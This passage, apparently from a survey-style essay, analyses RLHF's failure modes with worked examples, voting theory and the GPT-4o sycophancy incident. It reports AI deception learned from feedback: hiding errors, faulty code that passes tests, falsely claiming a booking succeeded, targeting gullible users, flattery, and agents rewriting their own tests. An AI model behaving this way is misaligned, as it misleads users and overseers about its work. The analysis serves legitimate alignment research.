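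There is such a change in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors, and undervalues ordinary success to compensate, fits the data perfectly but teaches the agent to hide its errors.

Another example has no such ambiguity. After installing Python, an agent can install a package called NumPy, and by default the agent logs only errors. A log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that it installed successfully or that the agent skipped it. But the return is a sum over steps, and the other logs contain enough information about individual steps to work out the value of skipping. The rater's judgement of the log that doesn't mention NumPy can then be used to work out the value of installing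 NumPy successfully without logging it.

In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the data in that case did not determine the return. They also prove that when the data do determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

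This would be much harder to apply to a real agent, because beliefs differ between raters and nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them. A developer could also pay for some complete inspections, or find a reliable way for raters to ask the model what happened.

### More convincing without being more correct

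In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.

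In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs. Its reward came from tests rather than human comparisons. It earned 1 for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, they judged the model's outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

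| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin flip. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

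Later work casts serious doubt on these results, notably Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because they made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. A reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic.

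If the bugs affected only the training, the evaluators still made real mistakes. The experiment would show that people can approve more wrong answers after flawed training, but it would be weak evidence about how often sound RLHF has this effect. The time limit probably mattered too, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training.

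### Learning which users to mislead

Developers can also train on ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, as the chatbot and other language models as the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and trained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings. They used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons.

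The conversations covered four subjects: personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which is deceptive inflation. It also learned to talk users out of the trip. When users wanted approval for a harmful habit, it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

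At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only some users easy to exploit, and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

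A penalty on average KL divergence does little to prevent this. Suppose the harmful behaviour requires a divergence of 5 nats in conversations with exploitable users, and the policy stays the same for everyone else. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average divergence is only 0.1 nats. Standard tests can miss the problem for a similar reason. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

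The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about its success, but the chatbot discouraged users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

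All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic. Their results show what training can do when exploitable users are present, but not how common such users are. The researchers expect paid labelers to be harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can then exploit only weaknesses that many labelers share. Real user feedback may have contributed to the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, which the next section discusses.

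### Guarantees about what seems good

Most of the earlier proofs still work if we replace true utility with apparent utility, but they then guarantee only that people get answers that seem good to them. A few results still apply to true utility.

| Earlier result | What remains when comparisons are biased |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic training and $\chi^2$ penalties | Low regret in apparent utility, if the data cover a good policy |
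| Distortion bounds for RLHF and Nash learning | A guaranteed fraction of the best average apparent utility |
| Groupwise learning | The same for each group, including a group of easily misled users |
| Sign estimator | The order of average apparent utilities, if they meet its symmetry assumption |
| Correlation bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | A bound on true utility, but only if the developer knows the proxy's correlation with it |
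| Limit from the KL budget | A limit of $\sqrt{K/2}$ on any change in average true utility, when utilities lie between 0 and 1 |
| Limit from the number of comparisons | The same ceiling on gains in true quality, within the model of Aouad and colleagues |

The KL limit holds whatever the labelers believed, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved. It applies to losses as well as gains, so with a divergence of 0.02 nats, average true utility can't fall by more than 0.1. But a few people can still suffer a large loss when the average changes little, as the example of the exploitable users shows.

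To see what bias adds to regret, write $J$ for average true utility and $\tilde J$ for average apparent utility. For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ and any policy $\pi^*$ that we would like to match,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[\tilde J(\pi^*)-\tilde J(\hat\pi)\big]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[b]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[b].$$

The sample guarantees bound only the bracketed term. The other two terms cancel if people overrate both policies' answers by the same amount. But training favours answers that people overrate, which tends to make $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[b]$ large.

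Pessimism doesn't correct this. It lowers the reward where data are scarce, but the bias can be just as large where data are plentiful, and more comparisons only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong value. Without a limit on the bias, the distortion bounds guarantee nothing about true utility, because a policy could always give an answer that seems worth 1 to everyone but has a true utility of 0.

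### Are preferences the right target?

So far, we have assumed that people have a true utility function that their comparisons might misreport. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued in 2024 that this is the wrong way to think about alignment. A preference records what someone chose but not why. Some values may not be comparable on a common scale. And utility theory gives no grounds for rejecting a preference that is cruel, or one that comes only from expecting nothing better. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

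Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that labelers usually have to choose between two answers even when they find them incomparable for lack of a common scale. A labeler might then choose at random and reverse the choice later, which can look irrational even if the labeler isn't.

Suppose someone can't compare a kind answer with a frank one, and picks each half the time. They prefer a slightly better version of the kind answer to the original 90% of the time, but they still can't compare it with the frank answer, so they again pick each half the time. No set of scores fits these three win rates. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the Bradley-Terry fit scores the frank answer halfway between the two kind ones. It then predicts that the better kind answer beats the frank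 one 64% of the time, which is a preference the person doesn't have.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to allow for incomplete preferences. They also want systems to represent their uncertainty about what a person wants, so that a system can leave a decision to the person when it is unsure. Such systems would still aim to satisfy preferences, but would avoid inventing preferences that people don't have.

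The usual reply to the broader objection is that any standard still depends on human judgement. Someone has to write the standard, resolve conflicts within it, and judge whether answers meet it. Those judgements can be wrong in all the ways described above. Current practice already mixes the two approaches, since InstructGPT's labelers followed written instructions instead of simply choosing what they liked.

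The choice of target still matters in practice. If the aim is to satisfy users' expressed preferences, a chatbot that earns a good rating by encouraging a harmful habit has succeeded. A standard for good advice gives the developer a reason to ignore that rating, as the filter in Williams and colleagues' experiment did in the more obvious cases. But whoever applies the standard may miss less obvious cases, such as a chatbot that talks a user out of a trip because it couldn't make the booking.

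## Do these bounds explain the failures seen in practice?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

### A flattering update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes these changes together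 weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Adding a new reward signal can reverse a ranking even if the existing signal stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The frank answer leads by 0.4 points if user ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they make up 40%.

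OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Its user trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they rely partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward.

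Estimation error is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. If the reward had mispredicted what users like, the trial users should have disliked the result. OpenAI's explanation suggests the feedback gap instead, because OpenAI says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Disagreement between users could also have produced the same trial results. Suppose the flattering version is worth 0.05 more to nine tenths of users and 0.9 less to the rest, who may be in a crisis when they ask for advice. Average utility falls by 0.045. With $\beta=5$, the flattering version still wins 51% of side-by-side comparisons, even though everyone's choices reflect what is good for them. The harmed users would then rate the update badly, whereas users taken in by flattery would rate it well. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes the ratings needed to tell which happened.

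The distortion bounds cover only the first possibility, and only for methods trained on comparisons rather than on a mix of reward signals. OpenAI planned remedies for both possibilities. It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when people like an answer and later regret it, and offer several default personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

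### Longer answers, higher scores

Reward models often favour long or well-formatted answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such traits "survivor features", because they still affect the score after training has reduced many human criteria to a single number. Its examples include wordiness, deferential formatting and an authoritative tone.

This can happen even if labelers never make a mistake. Suppose they care only about useful detail, which has a correlation of 0.8 with length in the training answers. The reward model measures length exactly, but its measurement of detail contains an error with the same variance as detail. If all the variables are Gaussian, and length and detail are in standard deviations, the best prediction of an answer's detail gives length a weight of 0.59 and measured detail a weight of 0.26. Padding an answer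 by one standard deviation of length then raises its score more than twice as much as adding one standard deviation of detail without making it longer.

More comparisons of the same kind would leave these weights unchanged. Adding padded answers would help because it would weaken the correlation between length and detail. If that correlation fell to 0.4, the weights would be 0.22 for length and 0.46 for detail.

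Labelers may also like padding, or disagree about how long an answer should be. A developer can begin to separate these cases by showing people the same answer with and without padding.

| What people choose | What the reward model prefers | Likely gap | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone picks the short version | The long version | Estimation | Comparisons that include padded answers |
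| Almost everyone picks the long version, but they learn no more from it | The long version | Feedback | Better judging, such as testing what readers learned |
| Some people consistently pick each version | One version for everyone | Aggregation | Letting users choose the length |

Wang and colleagues explain all such failures with a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis": human aims have many dimensions, a reward reduces them to one score, and strong optimisation exploits whatever the score leaves out. Because this explanation fits every row of the table, it doesn't help a developer choose a remedy. They also group flattery with wordiness, although labellers who dislike wordiness may still like praise.

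### Rankings of chatbots

Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer. Gölz and colleagues apply their analysis of RLHF to the site's rankings by treating each combination of a user and a task as one voter. They call a model's average utility over these voters its usability. The most usable model does not necessarily rank first.

For example, suppose model S has a slightly more pleasant style than model C on five sixths of prompts, worth 0.1 in utility. On the other sixth, C solves the user's problem and S gives a worthless answer, a utility difference of 1. At $\beta=5$, S wins 52% of comparisons, which puts it about 14 Elo points ahead, but C's average utility is 0.08 higher.

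All of that loss comes from aggregation, because the users notice every worthless answer. If they couldn't tell the models apart on half of the difficult prompts, S would win 56% of comparisons. The extra lead would come from mistaken feedback, which the distortion bounds don't cover.

Gölz and colleagues suggest that other voting rules might measure usability better, and leave this to future work. A different rule wouldn't help when S and C are the only options, because any rule that follows the majority would rank S first. Reporting results separately for the difficult prompts would show the difference, if users can judge those answers.

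### How large is β?

The distortion bounds grow with $\beta$, so their practical importance depends on its value. When a person's utilities run from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best, $\beta$ is the log-odds that they prefer the best to the worst. Suppose someone picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and the answers differ by 0.3 in utility. Then $\beta=(\log 3)/0.3$, or about 3.7, and the worst-case factor for Nash learning is about 1.9. But we can't learn the 0.3 difference from comparisons, and other values give very different results.

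| Utility difference at which people are right 75% of the time | $\beta$ | Worst-case factor for Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Published agreement rates don't settle the question. If InstructGPT's labelers had identical tastes, their 73% agreement would mean that each picked the better answer 84% of the time, by the first section's calculation. The factor would then be 1.8 if the typical utility difference were 0.5, and 8.3 if it were 0.1. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. At a difference of 0.3, that implies a $\beta$ of 6.3 and a factor of 3.1, compared with 5.5 and 2.8 for InstructGPT.

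But people don't have identical tastes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that challenges the view that disagreement between labelers is merely measurement error. If some of it reflects real differences, each person must choose more consistently than the agreement rate suggests, and these estimates of $\beta$ are too low. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again, after they have forgotten their first choices, would help measure each person's consistency. If they made the same choice 85% of the time, the implied $\beta$ at a difference of 0.3 would be 8.1 and the factor would be 4.0.

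The utility difference between the best and worst answers is 1 by definition, so comparing them doesn't require guessing it. But people almost never get such a comparison wrong, so a few careless clicks can distort the estimate of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is really 10 and people click at random 1% of the time, their choices imply a $\beta$ of only 5.3.

The scale is also partly arbitrary. Suppose a developer adds a terrible answer to the set that makes the range from worst to best three times as wide. Two answers that used to differ by 0.3 now differ by 0.1. People's choices between them haven't changed, but $\beta$ has risen from 3.7 to 11 and the worst-case factor from 1.9 to 5.5.

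### RLHF and the rules of fair voting

Some criticisms of RLHF don't depend on $\beta$. Voting theorists often judge a rule by whether it satisfies certain axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers four such axioms.

- **Pareto optimality:** if every comparison of two answers favours the first, it ranks higher.
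- **Majority consistency:** an answer that more than half of voters like best comes first.
- **Condorcet consistency:** an answer that beats every other in majority contests comes first.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if all the majority contests fit a single ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

Reward fitting can fail the last three because it ranks answers by Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite and beats each of the other colours head to head. But red wins seven pairwise votes in total, compared with six for blue and two for green, so the fitted reward puts red first.

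Whether red is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people prefer one colour to the other. If the three who prefer blue value it at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0, red's average utility is 0.94 and blue's is 0.60. Breaking an axiom can therefore raise average utility.

According to Xiao and colleagues, Noothigattu and co-authors showed in 2020 that reward fitting can violate pairwise majority consistency when some pairs get more comparisons than others. Ge and co-authors later found violations even with equal numbers of comparisons when the reward is linear in its parameters. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well despite these results because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that if exactly one labeler judges each pair of answers, the fitted reward satisfies both Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency.

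With one label per pair, every win rate in the data is 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score counts its wins. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins and gets the highest reward. The other two axioms can still fail. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in the labels, all three answers get the same reward, although A won its only comparison with B.

This is a weak explanation for RLHF's success, because the "majority" for each pair is a single person. Suppose 55% of the population prefer one answer to each of three others. If a different person labels each comparison, that answer wins all three only 17% of the time. If one labeler ranks all the answers to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, the theorem implies that the reward reproduces that labeler's ranking. The theorem also assumes that every answer has its own separate score, but a neural network pools what it learns from similar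 prompts. The win rates it fits are then effectively fractions again, rather than 0 or 1, and the Borda problem can return.

For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose a small change to the training loss. The developer replaces all the labels for a pair with the majority verdict and fits the reward as usual. The reward then ranks answers by how many others they beat. This method, called the Copeland rule, satisfies all four axioms when every voter supplies a complete ranking. In the earlier example with conflicting labeler instructions, it would choose the full answer, which has the highest average utility, instead of the cautious one.

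*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) also finds that Copeland has close to the best distortion of any deterministic rule when people's choices are random. But finding out which answer the majority prefers takes many labelers when the split is close. If 55% of people prefer an answer, a majority vote among three labelers picks it 57% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 270 labelers for each pair.

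Xiao and colleagues also suggest that a language model should answer in proportion to people's preferences. If three out of five people prefer an answer, the model should give it 60% of the time. A fitted Bradley-Terry reward contains those proportions, but training need not preserve them. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, a model trained with a KL penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ would give the majority's answer 98% of the time.

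### From the worst case to a typical population

A worst-case factor of 1.9 means that Nash learning achieves at least 52% of the best possible average utility in any population that fits the assumptions. This bound doesn't measure the typical loss, because the populations that come close to it are unusual, like the earlier one with the hidden minority.

Voting theory offers more optimistic results for average cases. *Optimal Voting* (2026) recounts Weber's finding that the Borda rule maximises total utility in the limit when voters' utilities are independent and uniform over an interval. Simulations extended this result to other distributions. Pivato found that Borda was very likely to choose the best option under several kinds of utility distribution.

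However, assuming independence makes the problem too easy. With 1,000 voters and ten options, independent uniform utilities give every option an average close to 0.5, and the best one averages about 0.514, so choosing at random would have a ratio of only about 1.03. In practice, people's preferences often vary with their needs, knowledge or background, so large groups may share the same tastes and their differences don't average out.

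Brodkey and colleagues measured this directly on human ratings in their coffee experiment. Nash learning had a ratio of 1.005 over the whole population, even though the bounds guarantee nothing for choices as consistent as the simulated ones. They did not test standard RLHF.

That result is encouraging, but the design limited how large the ratio could be. Under the KL budget, no policy could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The ratio also depends on treating the lowest rating as worth 0. Suppose the best policy has an average utility of 0.64 and the trained one 0.50, a ratio of 1.28. If the lowest rating were instead worth half as much as the highest, the averages would be 0.82 and 0.75, and the ratio would be 1.09.

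The harm to some groups grew with optimisation. When Brodkey and colleagues raised the KL budget from 0.05 to 1 nat, Nash learning served the whole population better but served women, people over 45 and people with less coffee expertise worse. Further optimisation moved the policy towards coffees that most people liked but these groups often didn't.

In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, standard reward fitting ranked about 12% of pairs in the wrong order. This error rate doesn't measure distortion, because it doesn't reflect how much better the lower-ranked answer was. Most of the mistakes could make little difference to users, or a few could be serious.

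### How much training still uses preferences?

In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe RLHF and related methods as central to steering language models towards behaviour that people prefer. They distinguish RLHF from training with an AI judge instead of human labellers, and from training on results that a program can check.

OpenAI's posts list the reward signals used in training but not their weights, so readers can't work out how much of the training rests on preferences. The weights alone wouldn't be enough to settle this. Suppose correctness makes up 95% of a reward and style the other 5%. If all of the model's answers to a problem are correct, they get the same correctness reward, so only style can affect which answers training makes more common.

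The distortion bounds apply to only some of these rewards.

| Source of the reward | Where human judgement enters | Do the distortion bounds apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by many people | In every label | Yes, if each person's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model |
| Users' thumbs ratings | In the ratings of those who choose to rate | Not directly, since nobody compares two answers |
| An AI judge | In the judge's training and instructions | Only if its comparisons reproduce those of a varied population |
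| A written rubric | In the choice of criteria, their weights and often the grading | No |
| Tests or an answer checker | In the choice of what to test | No |

A written rubric doesn't remove disagreement among users. If half of them want detailed medical advice and half want a referral to a doctor, whoever writes the rubric has to choose between them, and no theorem about comparisons bounds the resulting loss. An AI judge adds its own errors, and Wang and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots and preferred style.

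Checkable rewards avoid having to predict people's preferences but can still fail to measure what the developer wants. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a sound argument. An agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them, which Wang and colleagues class as an attack on the environment. Such an incident is a failure of the scoring system and provides no evidence about rewards learned from preferences.
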